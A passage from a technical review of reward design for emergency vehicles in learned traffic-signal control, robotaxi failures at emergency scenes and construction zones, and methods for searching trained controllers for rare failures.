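Ambulances waited about seven times as long as the average vehicle under the DQN and eight times as long under the timer, even though neither controller could tell an ambulance from a van. The most likely explanation is that ambulances took random routes across the grid, while much of the ordinary traffic probably kept to the main roads. The timer gives minor turns only five seconds of green per cycle. A van on the same routes would presumably have waited about as long. Measuring the delay of ordinary vehicles on identical routes would show whether this explanation is right.

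Lei and colleagues stress how much plain preemption delays other traffic. Its average delay was 28 percent higher than SignalClaw's in E1 and 40 percent higher in E2. But most of the gap in E1 comes from MaxPressure, which averaged 14.2 seconds without preemption. Preemption added only 0.6 seconds in E1 and 2.1 seconds in E2, where ambulances were two and a half times as frequent.

Nobody tested the DQN with preemption, the comparison a traffic engineer would most want to see. If preemption had added 0.6 seconds to the DQN's average as well, that average would have been 11.9 seconds in E1, with almost no delay to ambulances. This would nearly match SignalClaw for ordinary traffic and easily beat it for ambulances.

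All the event-aware results also depend on perfect detection. Lei and colleagues note that a real GPS-based detector can report an emergency vehicle 5 to 15 seconds late. At 50 kilometres per hour, the vehicle covers 70 to 210 metres in that time, so the delay could use up the whole 200-metre warning distance.

A breakdown was much less of a problem for the DQN. When a stalled vehicle closed one lane for five minutes, the DQN averaged 12.8 seconds of delay and SignalClaw 10.8. A blocked lane produces queues, which the DQN can observe.

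### Three reasons, and one that is missing

Lei and colleagues give three reasons for the DQN's failure. Two are that its training traffic contained no ambulances and that its observations did not mark them, and either would be enough on its own.

The third reason is weaker. Lei and colleagues argue that a single policy must handle every combination of events, whereas their design needs only one program per type of event and a fixed order of precedence. They tested this in a scenario that combined ambulances with a breakdown. SignalClaw had no program written for the combination, but it delayed ambulances by 18.5 seconds, compared with 82.7 seconds for the DQN. Splitting up the task probably makes it easier, but this comparison can't show that because the DQN couldn't detect ambulances.

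Their list omits the reward function. A DQN rewarded only for short waits would still have let twelve cars through before one ambulance, even if its training had included ambulances and it had a detector for them.

Lei and colleagues call the result "a fundamental limitation of RL for traffic events", which goes well beyond the evidence because no RL controller in the experiment received event inputs. They acknowledge this elsewhere in the paper, where they say they compared whole systems and leave an event-aware DQN to later research.

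Su, Deng and Sun did train such a controller. Their simulated grid is the same size, and every run includes an emergency vehicle whose route the controller knows in advance. The observations give the vehicle's distance from each junction on that route. The reward increases with every metre the vehicle advances, decreases with queues throughout the network and includes a bonus when the vehicle arrives. They trained a DQN and a second common RL algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), for 500,000 steps each.

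| Controller | Emergency trip (seconds) | Delay per other vehicle (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan with preemption phases | 142.3 | 12.4 |
| MaxPressure, no preemption | 118.7 | 11.9 |
| Immediate green at every junction | 98.7 | 18.6 |
| DQN | 108.4 | 14.2 |
| PPO | 95.2 | 13.8 |

PPO got the emergency vehicle through slightly faster than immediate preemption and delayed other traffic by a quarter less. The DQN took about ten seconds longer than immediate preemption but also disrupted other traffic less. RL can evidently learn this task when emergency vehicles are included in the reward, the observations and the training traffic.

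The absolute numbers should be treated with caution. Su, Deng and Sun give 120 seconds as the minimum travel time for a route of average length with no red lights, yet they report lower average times for several of their controllers. The reward as printed should also produce large positive returns, but the returns in their recorded training runs for another controller are between −1,500 and −200. The ranking of the controllers is more credible than the times, but it also needs to be confirmed in another simulator.

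### EMVLight and its three kinds of junction

EMVLight, a system by Su, Zhong and colleagues, plans the emergency vehicle's route and sets the signals at the same time. The two tasks affect each other, because changing the lights moves the queues, and the queues determine which route is fastest. Each junction stores the best next junction and the estimated travel time to the destination. It updates both by adding the current travel time on each adjoining road to the estimate of the neighbour at the other end, then taking the smallest total. To avoid confusing the driver, the system gives at most one new instruction per stretch of road.

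Each junction has its own learned policy, which picks one of eight phases every five seconds. Ordinary traffic enters the reward through *pressure*, a measure of how unevenly vehicles are spread across the junction. For an incoming lane $l$, the pressure is

$$w(l) = \left|\frac{x(l)}{x_{\max}(l)} - \sum_{m}\frac{1}{h(m)}\,\frac{x(m)}{x_{\max}(m)}\right|$$

where $x$ is the number of vehicles in a lane, $x_{\max}$ is the number it can hold, $m$ runs over the lanes that traffic from $l$ can enter, and $h(m)$ is the number of lanes on the road that contains $m$. If the incoming lane is 60 percent full and leads to a two-lane road whose lanes are 20 and 40 percent full, the pressure is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. The pressure of the junction, $P$, is the average over its incoming lanes.

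The reward at a junction depends on where the emergency vehicle is:

$$r = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the vehicle is approaching this junction} \\ -\beta P - (1-\beta)\,D & \text{if this junction is next on its route} \\ -P & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$D$ is the average density on the road from the first of these junctions to the second, and $\beta$ sets the balance between that density and ordinary pressure. Su and colleagues call the first junction the primary agent and the second the secondary agent.

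The primary junction loses a point every five seconds until the emergency vehicle has gone through, and its own reward no longer counts waiting cars. The secondary junction earns more by emptying the road that the vehicle is about to enter. Preemption that starts only when the vehicle comes within range of a detector can't prepare the road like this. Ordinary traffic still influences the primary junction somewhat, because during training each policy also receives a reduced share of the rewards at other junctions.

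Su and colleagues tested the system in SUMO on a grid of 25 junctions with four traffic patterns, and on a network of 48 junctions modelled on part of Manhattan, with traffic based on taxi records. They averaged each result over five runs. The table gives travel times in seconds for the first grid pattern and for Manhattan.

| Signals and route | Grid: emergency vehicle | Grid: all vehicles | Manhattan: emergency vehicle | Manhattan: all vehicles |
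|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed timer, no emergency vehicle | – | 353 | – | 1,650 |
| Fixed timer, preemption, fixed route | 257 | 372 | 487 | 1,811 |
| MaxPressure, preemption, updated route | 226 | 345 | 439 | 721 |
| EMVLight | 199 | 322 | 392 | 681 |

EMVLight had the shortest times in every column, and it also did best on the other three traffic patterns. These results do not show whether helping the emergency vehicle delayed other drivers, because the only run without an emergency vehicle used a fixed timer, and EMVLight handles ordinary traffic much better than a timer does. To measure any delay, someone would have to run EMVLight with and without the emergency vehicle.

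Another experiment on the grid shows more about the effect of leaving emergency vehicles out of the reward. When Su and colleagues gave the primary junction the ordinary reward, the emergency vehicle's trip lengthened from 199 to 320 seconds, longer than the 257 seconds it took with a fixed timer and preemption. Giving the secondary junction the ordinary reward lengthened the trip to 289 seconds. The training traffic contained an emergency vehicle in both cases, so a lack of examples can't explain the longer trips. However, the change may have removed an input as well as the reward, because ordinary junctions also receive no reading of the vehicle's distance.

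During training in the grid tests, one emergency vehicle set off in every 20-minute run, always ten minutes after the start and between the same two places. The policies may partly have learned that particular trip. The results show that the right reward works when the event is common and predictable, but they do not address the shortage of examples on real streets.

A longer paper, also called *EMVLight* (2022), extends the design to account for whether a road has room for other vehicles to form an emergency lane. Su's dissertation, *Facilitating Emergency Vehicle Passage in Congested Urban Areas* (2025), reports that the extended system reduced emergency travel time by up to 42.6 percent and average travel time by up to 23.5 percent.

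EMVLight assigns roles by a fixed rule, whereas the system in *Role-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Coordinated Emergency Traffic Control* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) learns them. At each step, it builds a graph of how traffic lights, ordinary vehicles and emergency vehicles relate in space and time, and uses it to infer a role for every light and ordinary vehicle. Each one's policy depends on its current role. In four public traffic scenarios, the method cut emergency travel time significantly compared with existing signal controllers and kept ordinary traffic moving efficiently. It also directs vehicles, which gives it an advantage over controllers that only set signals. On a real street, that part of the gain would depend on drivers following its directions.

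### What a saved second costs

Su, Deng and Sun also measured how much delay other drivers face for each second the emergency vehicle gains. They used a decision transformer, a network that learns from recorded runs to choose actions that fit a requested return. A dispatcher can ask for a higher return to speed up an urgent trip, or a lower one to spare other traffic, without retraining the network.

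The last column of the table is a rough estimate from their results. It multiplies the rise in delay per vehicle by the number of vehicles served, then divides by the seconds saved compared with the row above.

| Requested return | Emergency trip (seconds) | Delay per other vehicle (seconds) | Vehicle-seconds of delay per second saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| −400 | 138.2 | 5.4 | – |
| −200 | 124.5 | 6.7 | about 200 |
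| −100 | 108.7 | 8.2 | about 200 |
| 0 | 88.6 | 11.3 | about 300 |
| 100 | 72.4 | 16.8 | about 600 |

Each of the last seconds saved for an ambulance delays other traffic about three times as much as each of the first. Saving even the first seconds causes far more delay than the single-junction examples suggest, where counting an ambulance as 7 or 17 cars was enough to release it. Those examples left out what happens at other junctions and after the ambulance has gone. If the estimates are even roughly right, a weight that works at one junction could be much too small for a whole network.

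Whether 200 or 600 vehicle-seconds is a reasonable trade depends on how much each second matters to the patient. Su, Deng and Sun cite studies in which each minute of delay before defibrillation lowered the chance of surviving a cardiac arrest by 7 to 10 percent. At that rate, the 64-second difference between the DQN and SignalClaw in E1 would lower a patient's chances by about 7 to 11 percent. The 14-second difference between SignalClaw and plain preemption would lower them by about 2 percent, a loss that smoother traffic outweighs under Lei and colleagues' scoring. Most emergency calls are less urgent than a cardiac arrest, which is a good reason to let a dispatcher adjust the setting.

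### Learned signals on real streets

Little of this work has been deployed. In a 2022 review, Chen and colleagues knew of no RL signal controller in service and attributed this to four practical problems: unreliable detectors, unreliable communication between junctions, the difficulty of assuring agencies that a policy meets safety standards, and the variety of road users. Most of the simulations they reviewed assumed that all cars have the same size and free-flow speed, which excludes fire engines. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Traffic Signal Control*, still see significant hurdles to deployment. They say that existing controllers often overfit fixed traffic patterns and change the lights in ways that drivers don't expect.

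There are exceptions. Cabrejas Egea and colleagues and Zou and colleagues both report that their work is in use on real traffic. It is unclear whether preemption stays active at either site, and there appear to be no public figures on how long ambulances wait there.

Conventional preemption interrupts normal operation whatever the signal is doing. It should therefore work just as well when a learned policy has replaced the timing plan, provided that the policy sends its choices through the same signal controller. A city would still need to check this, because each make of controller handles preemption slightly differently. The National Academies advise engineers to test every application in the workshop before installing it.

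When the policy regains control after preemption, some approaches have unusually long queues and others may be empty. If the training simulation never included preemption, the policy was trained on little traffic like this and may clear the queues badly. Adding preemption to the simulation would provide that training, even if the reward still had no term for emergency vehicles.

Where only fire engines carry transmitters, an ambulance depends on the learned policy even when preemption is working. Cameras might let the controller recognise ambulances too. *VLMLight* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), for instance, uses images that show the type of vehicle, and a language model helps choose the response. At a junction without such a detector, the ambulance driver has to rely on the siren. In most places the law requires other drivers to yield to it whatever the lights show, so an ambulance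 can often edge through a red light that would stop it in a simulator. Real delays are therefore probably shorter than simulated ones, but each crossing on red carries a risk of collision that the delay figures do not include.

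## Emergency scenes, roadworks and sudden hazards for self-driving vehicles

A self-driving car has to get out of an ambulance's way, obey a police officer who contradicts a green light, and stay out of lanes that workers have closed. Developers have published research on software that imitates recordings of human drivers, learns by RL in simulation, or follows rules that engineers write by hand. Robotaxi companies can combine all three methods, but they don't disclose the proportions or publish the rewards they use, so an outsider can't tell from a robotaxi's mistake whether a reward term was missing. Recall filings describe what the cars did and how the company changed the software, but they don't mention RL or rewards.

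### Reward terms in two published systems

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has published research that combines imitation with RL. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, trained a driving policy on more than 100,000 miles of human driving in cities. In simplified form, training maximised

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\log \pi(a \mid o)\right]$$

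The sum on the left is the expected return. The part on the right, averaged over the recordings $D$, is high when the policy gives a high probability to the action $a$ that a human driver took after observing $o$. $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The reward had only two terms, one for collisions and one for leaving the road, so the policy had to learn everything else, including stopping at red lights, from the recordings.

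In the hardest test scenarios, combining imitation with reinforcement learning cut failures by more than 38 percent compared with imitation alone. The test counted only collisions and leaving the road as failures, the same events the reward covered.

A missing reward term should do less damage in a system like this, because people in the recordings pull over for sirens and the policy can copy them. But the policy still needs enough examples, and if a driver meets an ambulance on a call once in 1,000 miles, the recordings contain only about 100, as few as the signal controller encountered in 19 months of traffic. Drivers also sometimes use the shoulder or mount a kerb to let an ambulance through, and a penalty for leaving the road might discourage the policy from copying them if the penalty covered those surfaces.

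In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) at Apple trained a driving policy without human driving data. Copies of the policy drove among each other for 1.6 billion kilometres in a simulator called GigaFlow. The reward had terms for reaching a destination, collisions, leaving the road, running red lights, keeping to the lane and driving smoothly. The weights on these terms varied between simulated drivers, so the policy met both cautious and aggressive traffic. After training, it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents in simulation.

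| Event | Term in Waymo's 2022 research | Term in GigaFlow |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | Yes | Yes |
| Leaving the road | Yes | Yes |
| Running a red light | No, left to imitation | Yes |
| Emergency vehicle that needs to pass | No | No |
| Police officer directing traffic | No | No |
| Lane closed for roadworks | No | No |
| Flooded road | No | No |

Both rewards thus cover only one kind of rare critical event, collisions, and leave out most of the situations that lead to trouble with police and ambulance crews. Older driving rewards had the same gaps, but the gaps matter more in GigaFlow because it has no recordings to fill them. If no vehicle in the simulator has a siren and the right of way, more driving there won't teach a car to yield to one.

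Developers could write a reward term for yielding to emergency vehicles. Leaderboard 2.0, a public benchmark for the open-source driving simulator CARLA, multiplies a car's score by 0.7 when it fails to yield to one, the same factor as for running a red light. But this penalty applies only to the test score, and developers can train on any reward they like.

### The pedestrian in Tempe

The best-documented omission in a driving system involved an Uber test car, though nobody has shown that the car used RL. On the night of 18 March 2018, it struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road, away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in its 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, that Uber's design made no allowance for jaywalking pedestrians.

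The omission affected how the software predicted movement. The software tracked each object, assigned it to a class and predicted its path partly from a goal typical of that class. For example, a vehicle would normally continue along its lane, and a pedestrian near a crossing might be about to use it. The software assigned no such goal to pedestrians elsewhere, and it predicted that objects in the class "other" would stay where they were.

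Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then changed its classification several times and never identified her as a pedestrian. At each change, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she would go. Some of the steps were:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | Other | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | None |
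| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane, in the car's direction |
| 1.5 | Other | None, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before any emergency braking because it was worried about false alarms. The delay used up nearly all of the 1.2 seconds that were left. The car had been travelling at about 70 kilometres per hour. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, it would have needed about 27 metres to stop, and at full speed it covered that distance in 1.4 seconds. It could have stopped easily if the software had predicted her path two or three seconds earlier.

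A larger penalty for hitting pedestrians would probably have made no difference, because the gap was in the software's model of what people do, which did not predict that anyone would be in the way until the last moments. Similarly, the signal controller's reward penalises delayed ambulances, but its forty input numbers don't show them.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the safety driver's failure to watch the road while looking at her phone, and listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors. Uber later removed the one-second delay and changed how the software predicted pedestrians' movements. When the company reran the encounter in simulation, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

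### The regulator's warning about first responders

Robotaxis now carry passengers without a safety driver, so the software has to handle an emergency scene itself or get help from remote staff. On 8 July 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, wrote to driverless car developers about what it called a clear pattern of interference with police and other first responders. NHTSA (2026) had documented cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The letter doesn't name any company or give the number of incidents, so it can't show how common the problem is or whether it is growing.

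NHTSA called the fault a "functional insufficiency". ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise when nothing has broken, uses the same term for both gaps in a system's specification and limits in its performance. The term therefore applies to a car that drives through a line of flares, whether it failed to detect them or detected them but had no suitable response.

The letter also rejects the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". Scenes that are rare for each car can still be routine for a company's fleet. Waymo told reporters in November that it provides more than half a million trips a week, according to Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026). If one trip in 10,000 passes an emergency scene, the fleet passes more than 50 every week. A training run that samples trips at random would still include very few of these scenes.

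States have responded with rules for the companies. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reported in June that Texas had announced requirements for licensing, emergency response plans and closer oversight after robotaxis blocked first responders. In California, police can now cite a company when its driverless car commits a moving violation, and local officials can restrict access to an area during an emergency (Rodriguez, 2026, *Driverless cars can now get citations*). Companies in California must also answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, and officials can electronically request that a fleet leave or avoid an area within two minutes (California Insider, *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*).

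An electronic boundary works even if the driving software can't recognise a fire or a crime scene, as long as the software obeys the boundary. But someone has to draw it first, and a two-minute delay is long for an ambulance stuck behind a stationary car.

### Stopping for a school bus, then driving on

Waymo's cars have features meant to keep them from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form that manufacturers fill in themselves, Waymo reported that a software release in August 2025 had changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of others. After the change, a car that had stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights sometimes calculated that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove past the bus while the lights were still flashing.

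The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. By 17 November 2025 it had updated every car so that getting out of the way no longer took precedence over staying stopped for a school bus.

The software had separate behaviours for yielding to school buses and for stopping, but it ranked them wrongly in a situation where they conflicted. The features for priority vehicles had been in place before August without causing this fault, so testing them earlier in the year would have found nothing wrong. Engineers who add a reward term or a rule for ambulances face the same risk and would need to repeat their checks whenever they change another part of the software.

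The update does not seem to have ended the problem. NHTSA opened an inquiry on 6 November 2026 into whether the remedy was adequate, because most of the school-bus incidents it had identified happened after the update was complete. The causes of those later incidents are unknown. The NTSB is separately investigating the school-bus incidents in Austin, Texas.

### Water that the car detected

The next recall followed an incident on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo vehicle came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The vehicle detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down but kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

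The sensors detected the flood, so the fault lay somewhere between detecting the water and choosing what to do. The software may have given the water too little weight, classified it as passable, or had no instruction to stop for it on faster roads. A policy trained mostly on puddles, where slowing down is the right response, could slow down for a flood instead of stopping. A badly written rule could produce the same behaviour.

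Waymo's interim remedy left that choice unchanged and used weather-related controls and map changes to keep the cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and Waymo was still working on a final remedy when it filed.

### Entering closed freeway lanes

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo reports 13 occasions in spring 2026 when its cars entered freeway construction zones. Six were in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April, when cars drove past signs marking a ramp as closed. The other seven were in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, when cars drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

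Waymo attributed the fault to "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", a failure to recognise the construction zone, or both. The first problem resembles a wrong reward weight and the second a missing observation, so they need different repairs. Ranking hazards correctly is hard on a fast road because a car that swerves or brakes sharply to avoid a cone may cause a crash.

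Waymo addressed both problems by improving recognition, giving construction zones a higher priority and making the cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one. It also changed its operations to keep cars out of planned closures and let remote staff help more often. In a statement quoted by Quartz (2026), the company said it had "identified an area of improvement regarding performance around freeway construction zones." It began returning to freeways on 25 June and finished updating all the affected cars four days later.

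The problem came back in the autumn. Waymo counted eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On 5 November, three cars drove into an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles. Waymo released an update the next day to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days after the update, three cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*).

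*Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes another event that attracted more attention. On 6 November, highway patrol cars were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco while workers cleared debris from a crash. A Waymo car tried to pass the patrol cars and briefly drove onto the shoulder. An officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

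The public accounts don't show which part of the software was responsible. A reward for progress would favour passing slow cars on an open road, but a policy that imitates ordinary overtaking or a hand-written rule for slow traffic would also lead the vehicle to try to pass.

On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling them an "imminent hazard" because they kept entering active construction zones despite the restriction and corrections that followed the May incidents. The order became public on 17 November, and Waymo stopped freeway rides in its other markets too. The company said the incident on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions and described the episodes as "largely isolated incidents". Before the cars can return, Waymo has to give the DMV evidence that they can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles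 and other road situations.

Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, which appear to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no final remedy for that problem, so the cars stayed off freeways. The other concerned officers directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it followed a collision in which a car followed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. The car had apparently stopped as directed and then started moving again.

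The collision suggests a problem with memory. An officer's order to stop still applies when a passing lorry blocks the car's view of the officer. But a policy that acts only on its latest observation would treat the junction as an ordinary one again, even if its reward heavily penalised disobeying police. Waymo had finished updating the cars for this fault by 6 November, before it filed the recall.

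### Fewer injuries and a bad rare case

Over the same period, Waymo's overall safety record looked good. In November 2026, Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* reported the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. This is Waymo's own comparison, and it depends on choosing human drivers who face similar roads and traffic. But the difference is large enough that the comparison would have to contain a serious error for Waymo's cars to be worse than human drivers.

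An average like this says very little about emergency scenes. Suppose that a share $q$ of human drivers' injury crashes happen at such scenes, and that robotaxis encounter them as often as people do. Let $R$ be the robotaxis' crash rate as a fraction of the human rate. Then

$$R = (1-q)\,R_{\text{ordinary}} + q\,R_{\text{emergency}}$$

If $q$ is one in 1,000 and robotaxis have 17 percent of the human rate in ordinary driving, they could be ten times as dangerous as people at emergency scenes and still have an overall rate of

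$$0.999 \times 0.17 + 0.001 \times 10 \approx 0.18,$$

which is a reduction of 82 percent. These inputs are invented, and the real value of $R_{\text{emergency}}$ could be well below 1. The published average is compatible with either.

The 13 construction-zone entries from the spring barely affect the estimated reduction in injury crashes, because none caused a collision. At an assumed human rate of four injury crashes per million miles, human drivers would have had 1,080 over the distance and Waymo's cars about 194, a reduction of 82 percent. If all 13 entries had ended in injuries, the reduction would have been about 81 percent.

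Crash statistics leave out some of the harm. When a robotaxi blocks an ambulance, the patient may die even though no vehicles collided, and a reward based on crashes would leave this out too. Measuring such delays would require a separate record of how often self-driving cars meet emergency vehicles and how long they hold them up, with the same figures for human drivers.

Errors in a fleet also tend to repeat. When one person misreads a row of cones, the next driver may still read it correctly, but robotaxis running the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same place. This may explain why seven Waymo cars entered closed lanes in the Bay Area on one day in May. Several cars arriving at speed in one shift endanger a road crew more than the same number spread over a year, although both add the same amount to the average.

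## Searching a trained controller for rare failures

Ordinary testing runs a controller in typical conditions and counts its failures. When failures are rare, a long test may contain none and still say little about how often they happen. If the controller fails in a share $p$ of trials, the chance that $N$ independent trials contain no failure is $(1-p)^N$. The highest failure rate that would still give a clean test 5 percent of the time satisfies

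$$(1-p)^N = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{N},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After $N$ clean trials, a tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below $3/N$. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million clean trials.

The failure rate a test can rule out depends on what counts as a trial. Ten million decisions at the junction without a failure put the failure rate per decision below three in ten million. But only about 100 of those decisions involve an ambulance, so the test shows only that the controller holds fewer than 3 percent of ambulances. Showing that it holds fewer than one in 1,000 would take 3,000 ambulances, or nearly 50 years of traffic at one every six days. A simulator can get through those years faster, but the count starts again whenever engineers retrain the controller.

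In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested a simulated humanoid robot that had learned to stay standing. It fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester would have needed more than 300,000 random episodes for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one fall, which is more episodes than the robot's training had taken.

### A second agent that controls the disturbances

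Failure search uses simulation and optimisation to look for situations in which a trained controller fails. One widely used form is adaptive stress testing, which Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, set up as an RL problem of its own. The controller under test stays fixed. A second agent controls the disturbances, which can include anything random in the simulation, such as the wind or what other drivers do. The search works like this:

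1. The tester defines the failure event and a *miss distance*, $d$, which measures how close a run came to it.
2. At each step, the second agent picks a disturbance $x$, and the simulator works out how the controller and its surroundings respond.
3. The agent's reward for that step is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, so unlikely disturbances cost it more.
4. If the run ends in the failure event, the agent collects a large bonus, $R_E$. If not, it loses $d$.
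5. After many runs, the search returns the one with the highest total.

In symbols, where $s$ is the state of the simulation, the second agent's reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in the failure event} \\ -d & \text{if it ends without one} \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among runs that end in failure, the most likely one has the highest total. Without this term, the search would return useless results, because some failure is nearly always possible. For instance, an oncoming car can always swerve into the wrong lane at the last moment.

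At the junction, a tester might define failure as an ambulance waiting more than 60 seconds, with a miss distance of 60 minus the actual wait. A run with a 55-second wait scores better than one with a 10-second wait, so the agent earns more reward as it gets closer to a failure. Suppose the search finds two ways to cause the failure. One needs three disturbances that each have a probability of 0.1, for a total log probability of −6.9. The other needs a single disturbance with a probability of one in a million, for a log probability of −13.8. The search returns the first, which is 1,000 times as likely.

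The method doesn't need access to the controller's code. Lee and colleagues tested a compiled program with hidden internal state, so their agent chose seeds for the simulator's random number generator instead of choosing disturbances directly. The agent could return to any earlier point in a run by replaying the same seeds, then try different ones from there.

### Stress tests of ACAS X

The program was a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb, descend or level off when another aircraft gets dangerously close. Unlike the traffic-signal rewards in earlier sections, its objective was built around the rare event, a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes a large penalty for a near mid-air collision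 and small penalties for advising the pilot, reversing the advice or asking for a faster climb or descent.

ACAS X also avoids the shortage of examples that hampers RL. Its designers computed its table of costs by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the moment of a possible collision and calculates the expected cost of each piece of advice in every state. The calculation treats a state one second from collision like any other, however rarely it occurs in flight. It covered as many as ten million states and took about ten minutes on a desktop computer. This was feasible because the designers had a statistical model of how pilots and aircraft behave, and five variables are enough to describe a vertical encounter between two aircraft. A busy junction has far too many variables for such a table.

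The designers' model still didn't explicitly include approaches to parallel runways, where aircraft fly close together on purpose. In simulations of those approaches, ACAS X issued 2,783 more advisories than TCAS, the older system it was meant to replace, an increase of more than a third. Unlike an omission at the junction, which leaves an ambulance waiting, this one involved a routine event and led to unnecessary alerts.

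Testing ACAS X at random would be slow. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) points out that if a near-collision has a probability of one in a billion, estimating that probability reliably takes billions of simulated encounters. Lee and colleagues instead ran 100 searches with two aircraft, each from a different starting position, and found near-collisions in 18 of them. With three aircraft, they found near-collisions in 25 of 100 searches. In a separate comparison with two aircraft, random simulation found none in the same computing time as the search.

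The 18 percent is not a failure rate, because the starting positions were likely to lead to trouble and the second agent then made things worse. The other 82 searches don't show that ACAS X was safe from those positions, because Lee and colleagues say that when a search finds no near-collision, it is uncertain whether none was possible or the algorithm missed one.

In several of the failures, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot takes to respond, so one began to climb from below the other. In some three-aircraft encounters, every aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, and all three ended up flying at the same vertical rate while closing on one another. The developers already knew of this fault and were working on it.

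Lee and colleagues also searched for encounters that only one of the two systems handled. They searched from 2,700 starting positions and found 28 runs in which ACAS X had a near-collision and TCAS avoided one, and 39 in which the reverse happened. This kind of comparison suits software updates. Comparing Waymo's releases from before and after August 2025 in this way might have revealed the school-bus fault, if someone had defined passing a stopped school bus as a failure.

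### Learning from weaker controllers

A miss distance isn't always available. Uesato and colleagues recorded only whether a run failed, and their finished controllers failed too rarely for those results to guide a search. Earlier versions failed more often and, the researchers assumed, in related ways. So during training they recorded each run's starting condition, the stage of training and whether the run failed, and they trained a network on these records to predict the chance of failure. To find a failure in the finished controller, they drew many starting conditions at random, ran the controller only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it failed.

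They tested the method on the humanoid and on a simulated car driving round a track without hitting the walls. They also used the predictor to estimate failure rates to within a factor of three, with importance weighting to correct for the oversampling of dangerous runs. The table gives the number of episodes each task needed. The figures for finding a failure are medians over five controllers.

| Task | Random testing | With the predictor |
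|---|---|---|
| Find one failure: car | 1,000 | 5 |
| Find one failure: humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |
| Estimate the failure rate: car | 11,000 | 750 |
| Estimate the failure rate: humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The median speed-up in finding a failure was 198 times for the car and 3,100 times for the humanoid. Including the time spent training the predictor, the search was still 27 and 61 times faster, respectively, in wall-clock time. The predictor also helped in choosing between controllers. After 500,000 episodes of random testing on 50 versions of the humanoid, 36 had never failed, so random testing could not rank them. Guided testing identified a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would have chosen.

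The method depends on weak and strong controllers failing in related ways, which they don't always do. In Pan and colleagues' highway merge, only the larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp, so a predictor trained on the smaller ones would have had no examples of this failure. When the reward omits ambulances, the failure is easier to predict in this respect, because weak and strong signal controllers both hold ambulances at red lights. But the predictor can learn this only if ambulances appeared in training and someone recorded the holds as failures.

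### Making dangerous moments more frequent

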